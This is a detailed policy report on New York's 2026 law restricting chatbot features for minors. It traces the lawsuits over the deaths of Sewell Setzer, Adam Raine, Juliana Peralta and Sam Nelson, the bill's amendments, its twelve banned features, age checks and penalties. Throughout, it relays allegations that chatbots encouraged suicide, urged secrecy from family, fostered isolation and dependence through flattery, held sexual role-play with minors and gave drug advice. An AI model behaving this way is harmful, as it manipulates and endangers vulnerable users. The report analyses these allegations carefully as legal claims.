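On January 7, 2026, court filings showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC17 News reported. None of the reports names all five cases, but by September 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center had described five complaints against Character.AI, from those three states and Florida, where Garcia sued. Juliana's case is almost certainly among those settled.

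Very little about the terms is public, including whether the families received money and how much. The Florida filing described "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them", according to LexisNexis' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. This means that a mediator had helped the parties agree on the main points, but they still had to complete the agreement and get the court's approval. MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026) reported that the parties disclosed the settlement in requests to pause the cases. Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings.

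The settlements did not resolve the dispute between Garcia's account and Character.AI's denial. In Florida, the companies had lost their best chance to end the case early, and they would next have had to hand over internal documents and perhaps face a bereaved mother in front of a jury. The families also had reasons to settle, since they could have lost at trial and a trial would have made their children's most private messages public.

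About a week later, Character.AI and the families' law firm issued a joint statement promising to keep working together on youth safety. Such a statement is unusual after a dispute this bitter and may reflect the terms of the agreement, but it isn't evidence of what the chatbots did.

Common Sense Media left one of the settled cases, from New York, out of its fact sheet, so legislators reading it would not have learned that a family in their own state had sued. Lawyers for a 15-year-old girl from Saratoga County, whom they called Nina, alleged that chatbots on Character.AI drew her into sexual role-play and away from her family. In December 2024 her mother read about Sewell's death and blocked the app. Nina then attempted suicide. She stopped using the app and, according to her lawyers, recovered. Common Sense Media may have omitted the case because she recovered, or to respect a living child's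 privacy.

The day after the settlements became public, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, accusing it of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first case of its kind by a state. Private settlements bind only the parties that sign them, so they could not prevent Kentucky's suit.

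In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. When *60 Minutes* tried the app that December, its staff found it easy to lie about their age and get in. A link to mental health resources appeared after they wrote that they wanted to die, but they could close it and keep chatting for as long as they liked.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on October 13, 2026, two weeks before Hochul signed the law. It listed between $50 million and $100 million in assets, and its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The lawsuits were part of its trouble, though CNN also noted competition from far larger companies.

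Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform at the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Under the terms, Character.AI will not give the buyer the accounts or data of users under 18. A court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits against a company, so a trial over what Character.AI's chatbots did to any child now looks less likely than it did a year ago.

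### Sam Nelson

The "Sam" in the fact sheet is probably Sam Nelson, a college student in California who died on May 31, 2025. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI on May 12, 2026, the same month as the fact sheet. One of the groups representing them, Tech Justice Law, had also worked on the Setzer and Raine cases. The identification rests on the first name and these circumstances. The fact sheet's reference to harm to "kids" counts slightly against it, because Nelson was 19 when he died, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*.

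His death also differs from the others because it was an accidental overdose. His parents do not claim that he meant to die.

Like Adam Raine, Nelson first used ChatGPT for homework. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reported that he began using it in 2023, while still in high school, and that it at first refused to answer his questions about drugs. According to his mother's account in a Fox News report, he was 18 when he asked such a question and ChatGPT told him it could not give guidance. If she is right about his age, he may have had none of these conversations about drugs as a minor.

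His parents allege that ChatGPT later dropped its caution and gave him personal advice on taking drugs, including on the day he died. They say it told him that what he planned was safe, missed signs that he was in danger and did not tell him to get medical help. They also accuse OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards to keep people using the product, according to PPC Land (2026). Gizmodo reported that they are seeking damages and a court order making OpenAI pause ChatGPT Health, a feature it has since launched for medical questions.

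In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, the family's lawyers present all this as fact, as press releases about lawsuits usually do, but the claims remain allegations. The family sued in the same San Francisco court that is handling the Raine case.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death, and some of its arguments in that case might be stronger in Nelson's. Nelson was an adult when he died, so his family would find it harder to set aside the terms of use, and ChatGPT's early refusals suggest that its safeguards worked at least some of the time. But those refusals can also hurt the company, because if a later version answered a question that ChatGPT had once refused as too dangerous, a jury will want to know what changed.

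### Seven more suits against OpenAI

The fact sheet also cites seven lawsuits against OpenAI as evidence of harm: Shamblin, Irwin, Fox, Enneking, Madden, Brooks and Lacey. Common Sense Media grouped them as "AI Delusional Disorder" cases. The term is not a recognized medical diagnosis, and it fits some of the suits poorly because four of them concern deaths.

The plaintiffs in these seven suits asked in November 2025 to have their cases handled together with the Raines'. Two of the eight cases in that request involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. One was Adam, and the other was Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old from Georgia who died by suicide. The other six cases concern adults, including Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas. His family alleges that ChatGPT goaded him to ignore them before he died by suicide. Nolan described his case without naming him.

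Most of this list is therefore indirect evidence for a bill about minors. If ChatGPT did harm adults in the ways the lawsuits allege, it would be surprising if teenagers were safer, and the suits may reveal how OpenAI designed a product that both groups use. But the fact sheet gives no ages, and legislators who assumed all seven people named were children would have been badly misled.

### Role-play, advice and existing distress

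Sewell and Juliana used a companion app and, according to their families, became absorbed in romantic or sexual role-play with fictional characters. Adam and Nelson used ChatGPT, a general assistant that first helped with their schoolwork and later, their families allege, gave them dangerous advice. Common Sense Media argued in the fact sheet that young people who move from schoolwork to personal subjects are more likely to treat a chatbot's replies as advice from a trusted friend. Both ChatGPT cases fit that description, but two cases chosen by advocates can't show that it is generally true.

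Each family said that a young person repeatedly turned to a chatbot in private, and that the chatbot kept responding as the danger grew. At least two of the families learned only after the death how serious the conversations had been.

In three of the four cases, the hardest thing to establish is what the chatbot added to distress that was already there. *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (The Washington Post, 2025) reports that, according to her parents' lawsuit, Juliana was feeling isolated when she started confiding in Hero. Her parents also said she had mild anxiety but was doing well. Adam's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT. Teenagers may seek out chatbots because they are unhappy, in which case heavy use and suicide would be correlated even if the chatbots had no effect. Nolan noted that rates of isolation and mental illness among young people had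 also been rising.

None of this clears the companies, just as Adam's history does not settle his parents' case. Nina's suicide attempt after losing the app suggests that she was strongly attached to it, but it doesn't show how she would have fared if she had never used it or if her mother had ended her use more gradually. When Character.AI announced its own ban, lawyers for the families also warned about the effect of a sudden cutoff on young people who had come to depend on its characters.

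Nelson's case is simpler in one respect, because his parents do not have to show that ChatGPT changed his state of mind over many months. They have to show that it gave him particular advice, that he followed it, and that following it killed him. The chat records could settle much of that, though OpenAI could argue that he would have taken the same risks anyway.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 learned more about what chatbots write than about how it affects people. For a study released in September 2025, two researchers at the advocacy group ParentsTogether spent 50 hours on Character.AI posing as children and teenagers. They logged more than 600 instances of harm, about one every five minutes, including a chatbot posing as a therapist that advised a child to stop taking medication and hide this from a parent. The rate is alarming, but the researchers were looking for harmful responses, and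 they counted objectionable messages as harm, since no real child took part. The study also predates Character.AI's restrictions on minors.

General assistants did better in some respects. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media tested how ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots respond to teenagers with mental health problems. It found that they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but could not safely deal with the full range of conditions, and it rated the risk "unacceptable". Because the chatbots had improved, a test run in late 2025 reveals little about the one Adam was using that spring, and even less about the one Juliana used in 2023.

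In the same assessment, Common Sense Media wrote that three in four teenagers use AI "for companionship", including emotional support. But in the group's own survey, far fewer reported using an AI companion for emotional support.

Tests like these show that a child could receive a dangerous reply. To find out whether such replies cause suicides, researchers would need to follow young chatbot users and non-users who were equally distressed at the start. They would need a very large group, because suicide is rare even among distressed young people, and they could not ethically assign anyone to receive harmful messages. They would also have to consider that chatbots may help some users, since nearly all the young people in RAND's survey who had sought mental health advice from one called the advice at least somewhat helpful.

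The companies are best placed to begin such work because they hold the conversations and can see which users were in trouble before a chatbot's behavior changed. Outsiders face legal obstacles even to basic safety tests. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the Senate in October 2025 that platforms' terms of service create "significant legal uncertainty" for independent testers (Torney, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, 2025). His group would benefit from easier access, but the same uncertainty also keeps out researchers who might reach a different conclusion.

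## How the bill was written and changed before it passed

Supporters of the New York bill presented it from the start as a response to tragedies. When State Senator Kristen Gonzalez announced it in January 2026, her office wrote of "tragic outcomes", and Assembly Member Alex Bores named Adam Raine when the Assembly passed it in June. The clauses most closely related to the deaths, which forbid chatbots from promoting suicide or encouraging secrecy, were in the first version and hardly changed. Legislators rewrote other parts and removed the right of injured users to sue. No recorded reason for these amendments refers to a particular death.

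### Article 47 and its limits

New York already had a law on companion chatbots. Hochul proposed it in her 2025 budget, and it took effect on November 5, 2025, as Article 47 of the state's General Business Law. It applies to AI systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

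Operators must tell users at the start of each session and at least every three hours after that that they are talking to a machine. They must also have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and direct the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day of violation, and the fines go to suicide prevention. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) that Article 47 has no separate safeguards for minors.

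Gonzalez chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee. Her office wrote in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* that parts of the law came from two of her bills, and referred to news stories about the "deeply troubling consequences" of using chatbots for company, without naming anyone. The Legislature passed that budget in May 2025, three months before the Raines sued OpenAI, so Adam's case could not have prompted Article 47. The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death had been public since October 2024, and one of the stories may well have been about it.

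Hochul warned of "dire outcomes" in an open letter to AI companies marking the law's start. In a statement quoted by WSHU, Attorney General Letitia James called the stories of people whom chatbots had encouraged to hurt or kill themselves "heartbreaking". Less than three months later, James was supporting a second law.

Neither she nor Gonzalez mentioned Article 47 when they announced the new bill, so their reasons for wanting more have to be inferred from its contents and their allies' arguments. A chatbot that reminds a teenager every three hours that it is a machine can still act as a girlfriend between reminders. Common Sense Media objected to the relationship itself, writing in its fact sheet for legislators that chatbots simulate intimacy through constant availability and validation, and that the resulting attachment can displace a child's real relationships.

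The fact sheet also argued that general-purpose chatbots, which even more young people use, can cause the same kinds of harm as companions. Article 47 may not cover them, because a system must meet every part of the definition to count as a companion.

Crisis referrals have limits too. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If that is right, a rule requiring referrals might have done little for him.

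The CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies that opposed the bill, replied that New York was adding a second layer of regulation before anyone could measure the effect of the first. Article 47 had been in force for seven months when the Legislature voted, and the state had published no evidence of its effect. The group's claim that the bill "completely ignores" the earlier law was weaker, because every Senate print (a numbered version of a New York bill) stated that Article 47 would remain in force. The drafters also seem to have borrowed from Article 47, because the new bill aims to keep from minors two of the features that define a companion under that law, unprompted emotional questions and memory of personal matters.

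### The bill of January 2026

Gonzalez introduced the bill, S.9051, on January 27 and announced it two days later in *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. She had developed it with James's office and Common Sense Media. The announcement said the bill aimed to protect children from companion chatbots, "which have led to tragic outcomes", but did not name any of the children or give the number of such outcomes. James spoke of children's exposure to "inappropriate and dangerous content", a broader complaint that is much easier to document than a death caused by a chatbot.

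James was an unusual partner in drafting the bill because it gave her office the job of enforcing it and the power to write detailed rules and add to the list of forbidden features. Her help made practical sense, since an attorney general knows which laws are hard to enforce, but she also stood to gain a good deal of authority from the bill.

The first version of the bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), covered general assistants as well as companion chatbots and called them all "advanced chatbots". For minors, it prohibited many ways of simulating companionship, from posing as a friend, coach or romantic partner to using the words "I", "my" and "me". It also prohibited encouraging users to keep their conversations secret, isolate themselves or avoid seeking help from appropriate adults. Another clause covered responses that promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm,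 disordered eating, drug abuse or substantial physical harm to others.

Anyone injured by a violation could sue for compensation and for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. If a user harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would presume that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise.

That presumption would have greatly helped a family like the Raines, who have to prove causation themselves. Under the January bill, if a New York family proved the encouragement, the company would have had to explain why it hadn't mattered. Whoever drafted the clause probably had lawsuits like theirs in mind, because it addresses the weakest point in such cases. The announcement mentioned civil suits by affected users but not the presumption.

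When the committee voted on February 25, Gonzalez's office cited the Character.AI and Google settlements, the closest it had come to identifying the incidents behind the bill. Bores introduced the Assembly version, A.10379, on March 3. He was also running for Congress, and Bloomberg Government reported that he had made AI regulation one of his main political priorities.

A week later, at a press conference on March 10, the sponsors and Common Sense Media tried to speed up the bill's passage by asking for it to go into the state budget, as Article 47 had the year before (*NY Lawmakers and Common Sense Media Demand Passage of Online Protections*, 2026). The attempt evidently failed, since the bill was still moving separately in May.

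The bill met little resistance from legislators. The bill tracker FastDemocracy lists two early Senate votes, 7 to 0 and 20 to 0, apparently by the two committees that considered it. Gonzalez was the only sponsor in January. By May she had eight cosponsors, including the Republicans Jack Martins, Anthony Palumbo and William Weber, and by June 13.

### The amendments of May 11 and June 1

The Senate amended its bill on May 11 (print A) and June 1 (print B). The Assembly amended its version on the same days, but it had already issued a print A on March 23, so these amendments became prints B and C. The text that passed is print B in the Senate and print C in the Assembly, which the New York State Assembly's *A10379 Summary* lists as the same bill.

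| | January 27 | May 11 | June 1 (passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by injured users | Allowed | Removed | Removed |
| Chatbot calls itself "I" or "me" | Forbidden | Ban removed | Ban removed |
| Flattery | Forbidden if put above safety | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Promoting serious harm to others | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not listed |
| Narrow research and efficiency tools | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
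| Maximum civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $25,000 per violation | $25,000 per violation |
| Start date | 180 days after becoming law | 180 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

FastDemocracy lists the dates of these changes but not the reasons for them. Gonzalez's office did not explain the first round of changes in the release it issued four days later, and no explanation of the second round is on record.

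For bereaved families, the most important change was losing the right to sue under the new law. The version the New York State Senate reprinted on May 11 included neither that right nor the presumption about causation, and it left enforcement to the attorney general alone, as Article 47 does. Families can still bring ordinary claims for negligence or defective products, as the Raines did in California, but they would have to prove causation without help from this law, and only the state can collect its penalties. The January announcement promised civil action by affected users, so it does not accurately describe the law that passed.

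The same print rearranged the forbidden features into the twelve lettered items, (a) to (l), that are now law. Legislators softened some of the text but made other parts stricter. The January bill prohibited flattery only when a chatbot prioritized it over the user's safety, but in May the drafters dropped that condition and prohibited flattery altogether. They also added a clause against deceiving minors about a chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature", and a definition of deception that covers even "credulous and unthinking minors".

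Print B, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), replaced the term "advanced chatbot" with "covered AI companion". It kept the core of the definition word for word, adding only that it includes companions as Article 47 defines them. Because the new name sounds narrower, a legislator who read only the title might have wrongly thought the bill no longer applied to general assistants.

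They also removed "substantial physical harm to others" from the clause on suicide and self-harm. This is the hardest change to explain, because the main business memo against the bill did not ask for it, and it is difficult to see who would have argued for letting chatbots give children such responses. The change did not affect how the bill dealt with the four deaths that Common Sense Media had cited, none of which involved violence toward others.

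The deletion explains one difference between the final law and Common Sense Media's fact sheet, which listed harm to others, as the bill did until June 1. The sheet's figure of $5,000 per violation is wrong, since the maximum was $25,000 in every Senate print. The group may have taken the number from New York's law on addictive social media feeds, which has a $5,000 penalty and which the bill refers to for its age checks. The sheet also described the flattery rule roughly as it stood in January, so the group may not have updated the whole sheet.

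Under the old wording, a bill signed on October 28 would have taken effect in late April 2027. Fixing the start date at January 1 brought the law into force almost four months earlier, though legislators could not have known in June when Hochul would sign it.

### What business groups asked for and got

The Business Council of New York State, which lobbies for employers, made the most detailed case against the bill in a memo dated May 9, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026). It said it shared the sponsors' goal of keeping children safe online but thought the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The memo was about the January text, which was also the text of the Assembly's print A.

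The Business Council's best objection was to the ban on first-person pronouns. It pointed out that a shopping assistant that told a teenager "I found three options for you" would have been offering an unsafe feature, as would almost every other chatbot in use. The clause would have made it hard to offer minors any chatbot at all. The sponsors presumably wanted to stop chatbots from sounding like people, but the word "I" does little to make a shopping reply sound human.

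The council also opposed private lawsuits and preferred to leave enforcement to the attorney general. It argued that punitive damages and the presumption about causation would attract lawyers looking for settlements and expose small educational companies and nonprofits to unpredictable costs. The CCIA had made a similar objection in February, warning of "costly and questionable claims based on subjective criteria".

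Print A fully met both objections. The council's memo is dated Saturday, May 9, and the new print came out that Monday, which left very little time to read the memo, negotiate and redraft the bill. But the council may have written and circulated its arguments earlier, since the memo describes Article 47 as less than six months old, and by May 9 it was slightly older than that. Industry pressure is a plausible reason for the change, as is a wish to match Article 47 or to win over hesitant legislators. No one involved has publicly confirmed any of these reasons.

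A third objection was to the liability of developers. The January bill let injured people sue "any responsible party", including a company that had built a model but had no dealings with the people who used it. The council called this liability without control. The drafters removed developers from the definition on June 1, but by then the change had little effect, because the term "responsible party" had mattered only in the section on private lawsuits, which had been removed in May. The remaining prohibition applied to operators, and a company such as OpenAI, which both builds its model and provides it to the public, is an operator.

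The council got part of what it wanted on exemptions. It had complained that the bill would cover tutoring programs, reading assistants and research tools, and that students who couldn't afford private tutors would suffer most if companies withdrew them. In June the drafters exempted systems that provide only research help, technical assistance or "efficiency improvements", as long as they cannot respond on other topics. They did not add the education exemption the council had requested. A narrow homework tool might qualify as research or technical assistance, but a general assistant that a student uses for homework would not.

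The drafters did not act on most of the council's other objections. They kept the broad definition and the rule against using personal information more than twelve hours old, which the council considered arbitrary. They also kept the ban on personal opinions, although the council had warned that it would stop a tutor from saying "I think you did a great job on that answer". They did not give companies a chance to fix a violation before facing penalties, or add a defense for chatbots that clearly disclose what they are. The attorney general's power to add forbidden features even grew slightly, extending after May to features that deceive minors.

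The council also raised a reasonable objection to the age checks. The bill defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18, yet it requires operators to check ages before offering the forbidden features to anyone, so an operator can't avoid the rule by not asking. The council called this a contradiction and warned that companies would have to collect sensitive data on adults as well. The June text added limits on keeping that data and required a choice of age assurance methods, but operators still had to check ages.

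### Maria Raine's visit to Albany

On May 12, the day after the first round of amendments, Gonzalez introduced Adam Raine's mother, Maria, on the Senate floor. Gonzalez described her as a therapist, mother, advocate and founder of the Adam Raine Foundation, according to the official transcript, *Regular Session* (2026). She told the chamber Adam's story and gave his mother a proclamation honoring her work.

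Common Sense Media and the National Association of Social Workers had arranged the trip. Raine and the two groups also met legislators to discuss S.9051 and a separate bill on chatbots in mental health care, according to *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymembers Steve Otis and Michaelle Solages* (2026). In that release, Gonzalez said that Adam had "died by suicide with the help of ChatGPT", and Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media said that a chatbot had "coached" him. Both stated as fact what the Raines allege and OpenAI disputes. In January, Gonzalez's office had mentioned only unnamed outcomes, but senators could now connect the bill with one boy's story, which they had heard in their own chamber.

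There is no sign that the visit changed the text. The bans on promoting suicide and encouraging secrecy were already almost four months old, and the drafters' June 1 amendments added no protection that seems to come from Adam's case. The right to sue, which Raine was herself using in California, had been removed from the bill the day before she appeared on the floor, and it was not restored. Her visit may have affected votes more than wording, though the bill had met no opposition in committee and was already in a strong position.

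### The votes of June 4 and 5

The Senate passed print B on Thursday, June 4, by 60 votes to 0. *The Stenographic Record* (2026) shows the secretary reading out the bill's number and start date, calling the roll and announcing the result. No senator spoke about the bill, though senators sometimes name the people they have in mind when they explain their votes. Three bills later, Senator April Baskin explained her vote on a jail bill by telling the story of a woman who had died in custody in her county.

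The Assembly approved the bill unanimously on Friday, June 5. Bores acknowledged that technology and business groups had strongly opposed it, Bloomberg Government reported, but he said the reason to go ahead was to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. He said legislators "cannot look New York parents in the eyes any longer" and say they weren't taking children's safety seriously.

His argument assumes that ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death, which the California court has yet to decide. A legislator doesn't need that proof to act. It would have been enough to argue that a chatbot may have made a suicidal boy's situation worse, and that companies can prevent this with measures whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks. But that argument depends on how well the law's restrictions would work, and the unanimous vote is little evidence of that.

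Gonzalez claimed more cases than Common Sense Media, which had given legislators four first names and seven lawsuits, most of them about adults. City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* quoted her on "dozens of tragic, chatbot-related cases around the country", which the outlet explained as teenage suicides that "could be traced back" to conversations with AI. Her "dozens" is believable if it includes adults and people who survived, but neither she nor the outlet listed the cases, and no court had traced a teenager's suicide to a chatbot.

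Only one account, Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* (2026), reports Bores saying that a particular case, that of a 16-year-old, inspired the bill. The age fits Adam, but the account is an AI-written summary of the debate that calls the sponsor "Boris" and gets the law's start date wrong, so it is weak evidence for his exact words.

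The campaign for a bill probably began before Adam's death became public. On the day of the Assembly vote, Common Sense Media said it had been working on the legislation for more than a year, which would mean it started before the Raines filed their lawsuit in August 2025.

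## What the law forbids, and how far it answers the deaths

Article 48 keeps twelve features from minors, and these cover much of what the bereaved families say chatbots did to their children. But the law applies only to users in New York, and none of the four young people whose deaths its supporters cited lived there. And although it limits what a chatbot may write, it does not require the company to get help for a child in danger.

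### The twelve features

In the text published by the New York State Senate, unsafe features are "design features" that do any of twelve things "at any point" in a conversation. The table groups these twelve things by purpose and lists related allegations in the last column. All the allegations come from the families or their lawyers, and no court has decided whether they are true.

| Purpose | Clauses | What a chatbot may not do with minors | Related allegations |
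|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as human or as a friend | (a), (b), (g), (h) | Suggest that it is human, alive or has feelings; claim a personal or professional relationship or a role of authority; mislead minors about being a machine; simulate companionship in other ways the attorney general identifies | Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta: absorbing role-play with characters. Adam Raine: ChatGPT posed as the only one who understood him |
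| Emotional engagement and flattery | (c), (d), (e), (k) | Offer personal opinions or emotional appeals; flatter; ask unprompted questions about feelings; put engagement above safety | Adam: a design that validated him and made him dependent |
| Reuse of personal information | (f) | Use health or personal details from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago | Adam: memory that deepened his attachment |
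| Secrecy and isolation | (j) | Encourage secrecy, self-isolation or avoiding help | Adam: advice not to open up to his mother. Juliana: isolation from family and friends |
| Self-harm and drug use | (i) | Endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Adam and Sewell: encouragement of suicide. Sam Nelson: advice on taking drugs |
| Sexual content | (l) | Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Sewell and Juliana: sexually explicit conversations |

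A match in the table does not prove that a case inspired a clause. The lawsuits are similar, so a clause that fits one child's case often fits another's. Some clauses also seem to come from Article 47.

### Friendship, flattery and memory

Clause (a) covers any suggestion that the chatbot is "a real or fictional individual or character" that is human, is alive or has human emotions. The word "fictional" matters because Character.AI's users mostly knew they were talking to invented characters. Labelling the characters as invented would satisfy much of Article 47, but Article 48 would still forbid a fictional prince who professes love.

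Clause (b) extends the ban to professional relationships and positions of authority. It would cover the chatbot that posed as a therapist in ParentsTogether's tests of Character.AI, and perhaps a chatbot that calls itself a student's tutor.

The clauses on engagement match the Raines' claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep their son talking. Clause (k), which forbids optimizing engagement at the expense of safety, comes closest, though it may also be the hardest to enforce. The attorney general can see a flattering reply on the screen but would probably need a company's internal documents to show that it valued engagement over safety.

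Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a post on a small blog, notes that the governor's summary of the law left out the provisions on flattery, personal opinions and engagement. These are among the law's most ambitious provisions.

The memory rule in clause (f) covers anything the user said in a previous session, even if it was less than twelve hours ago. If a girl mentions her parents' divorce, closes the chat and starts a new session ten minutes later, the chatbot is not allowed to use what she said. This would make it harder for a chatbot to build the intimate picture of a child that Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, objected to in the Senate.

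Clause (f) could also make a chatbot less safe. The Raines fault OpenAI for failing to act on months of warning signs in their son's account. If a boy revealed a suicide attempt to a chatbot, the clause would bar it from using that information when he asked a worrying question a week later. The clause has no exception for protecting the user. An operator could argue that a separate monitoring system is not a feature it provides to users, and the attorney general could settle the point in her rules. Until she does, a cautious company might discard the history it would need to recognize a worsening crisis.

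### Suicide, secrecy and the missing duty to act

Clause (i) forbids outputs that endorse, promote or "facilitate" suicide. The word "facilitate" matters for a case like Adam's, in which the family alleges, in part, that the chatbot gave practical help. The state could call that help facilitation without having to show that it was also encouragement. The clause also makes no exception for a user who gives an innocent reason for asking, as Adam allegedly did.

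In the table, clause (j) most closely matches the exchange of March 27, 2025, in which ChatGPT allegedly advised Adam not to let his family find out. If the Raines' account is accurate, a chatbot that gave a minor in New York the same advice would violate the law.

The law fits Juliana's case much less closely. Her parents mainly allege that a chatbot failed to respond adequately when she said she was suicidal. Article 48 bans harmful replies but does not require a chatbot to end a conversation, alert a parent or call for help, so a bland reply to a desperate message might not violate it.

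Article 47 partly fills this gap by requiring crisis referrals, and it would probably cover the kind of chatbot Juliana used. But it may not apply to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, so neither law does much to address the Raines' complaint that ChatGPT should have stopped.

It is also unclear whether the phrase "design features" covers malfunctions. Companies train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but the training sometimes fails. A company could argue that a harmful reply was a malfunction, not a feature it designed or offered. The words "at any point" favor the state, as does the lack of any requirement that the company acted knowingly or carelessly. But on the state's reading, a single bad reply among millions could break the law, and no company can currently guarantee that its chatbot will never produce one. A court may look for a reading between the two.

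New York forbids the features outright, while other states' companion laws generally require a safety mechanism or "reasonable measures" against emotional risks, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. This makes the state's case simpler than a family's in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a penalty without proving that the chatbot caused anyone's death. She would need to prove causation only to recover damages.

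### How age assurance works

The law requires an operator to check a person's age only before offering them the restricted features, though Yanes and LaCasse both reported that companies must verify users' ages. An operator could avoid checks by giving everyone in New York a version without those features. Adults would then lose a chatbot that remembers their personal circumstances or gives opinions, so large companies will probably prefer to check.

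The approved methods come from Article 45, better known as the SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive social media feeds for minors. The attorney general issued final rules under that act on July 28, 2026. According to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), they allow three kinds of age assurance:

- Age estimation judges a person's age from a physical or behavioral characteristic, for example in a selfie or a voice recording.
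- Age inference draws a conclusion from other verified information, such as activity on the platform or records associated with an email address.
- Age verification relies on government identification or an official record.

An accredited outside tester must certify each age-assurance method every year. The rules limit how often a method may mistake a minor for an adult, with looser limits for older children. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives maximum error rates of 1% for ages 8 to 13, 2% for ages 14 and 15, and 8% for age 16. ZwillGen reports a limit of 15% for age 17.

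Those rules take effect on January 25, 2027, more than three weeks after Article 48 does. Until then, operators must follow interim standards in Article 48, which have no numerical limits. Operators must offer more than one method, and each must reasonably guard against circumvention. At least one must work without government identification or let the user remain anonymous to the operator.

Suppose that in February 2027 a 16-year-old in Buffalo tells a general chatbot that he is 21. The law applies because the chatbot can discuss any subject and he is in New York. The operator cannot rely on his claim to be 21, because the interim standards accept a user's own word only from someone who says they are a minor, and the permanent rules require one of the three methods above. If he had said he was 16, the operator could have taken his word and kept the restricted features off.

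The operator can now leave him with the restricted version or offer him a proper age check. He chooses to send a selfie instead of identification. Software that performs exactly at the legal limit will classify 8 of every 100 16-year-olds as adults. If he is one of the eight, the operator may lawfully give him the full version, because it has used an approved method and does not know his real age.

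A week later he mentions that he is about to turn 17. Article 48 protects any user the operator actually knows to be a minor, whatever an earlier check showed, so the restrictions should return. But the law doesn't define when a company "knows" something that a user has told only its software. Mondaq's *AGs Fight to Keep Kids Safe* reports that the attorney general's 2025 proposal for the SAFE rules counted a minor's own statement if the company could reasonably connect it with the user, though the final rule may differ. In Adam's case, his parents allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age. It would be strange if a company could store a user's age and still claim not to know it.

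Parents cannot waive Article 48's restrictions for their children, although the SAFE for Kids Act lets them consent to addictive feeds. A mother who thinks her 17-year-old would benefit from a chatbot with a long memory cannot turn that feature on for him.

Age checks will also mistake some adults for minors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute noted that the SAFE rules require testers to measure these false rejections and platforms to offer an appeal, but it argued that accuracy standards for these errors would go further. An adult who looks young might be limited to the restricted chatbot until an appeal succeeds.

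Age checks raise privacy concerns for everyone who takes one. Article 48 requires operators to delete information collected for a check immediately afterward, except where they need to keep it to comply with the law. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* reports that platforms must keep certain records for at least five years, including the date and result of each determination. If those duties extend to chatbots, operators may delete the selfie but will still have a record that someone took the check.

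### Penalties and the meaning of "violation"

Only the attorney general can enforce Article 48. She can sue companies inside or outside New York and can act on a complaint from the public or on her own initiative, even before a violation occurs. Her office must run a website for complaints.

She can ask a court to stop the conduct, make the company give up its profits and award damages for the harm. The court can also order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Losing a model that took months to train could hurt a company far more than a fine. According to the ABC News report, a chatbot could even be shut down.

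The law voids any contract term that would waive or shift liability under it, so companies cannot use their terms of service to escape that liability. OpenAI has invoked limits on its liability against the Raines, but that defense would not work against New York's attorney general.

The civil penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, but the law does not define a violation. If a chatbot flattered 100 New York teenagers ten times each, the maximum penalty would be $25,000 counting the feature as one violation, $2.5 million counting each teenager, or $25 million counting each flattering reply. Article 47 avoids this problem by setting its penalty per day.

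The wording gives some support to counting violations by user, since it forbids providing unsafe features "to a covered user". But each feature offered to that user could count separately, and so could each conversation. The attorney general might address this in her rules, and a judge can order less than the maximum. Until someone settles the question, a company can't calculate how much it could owe, which may make large companies more careful and small ones reluctant to serve New York.

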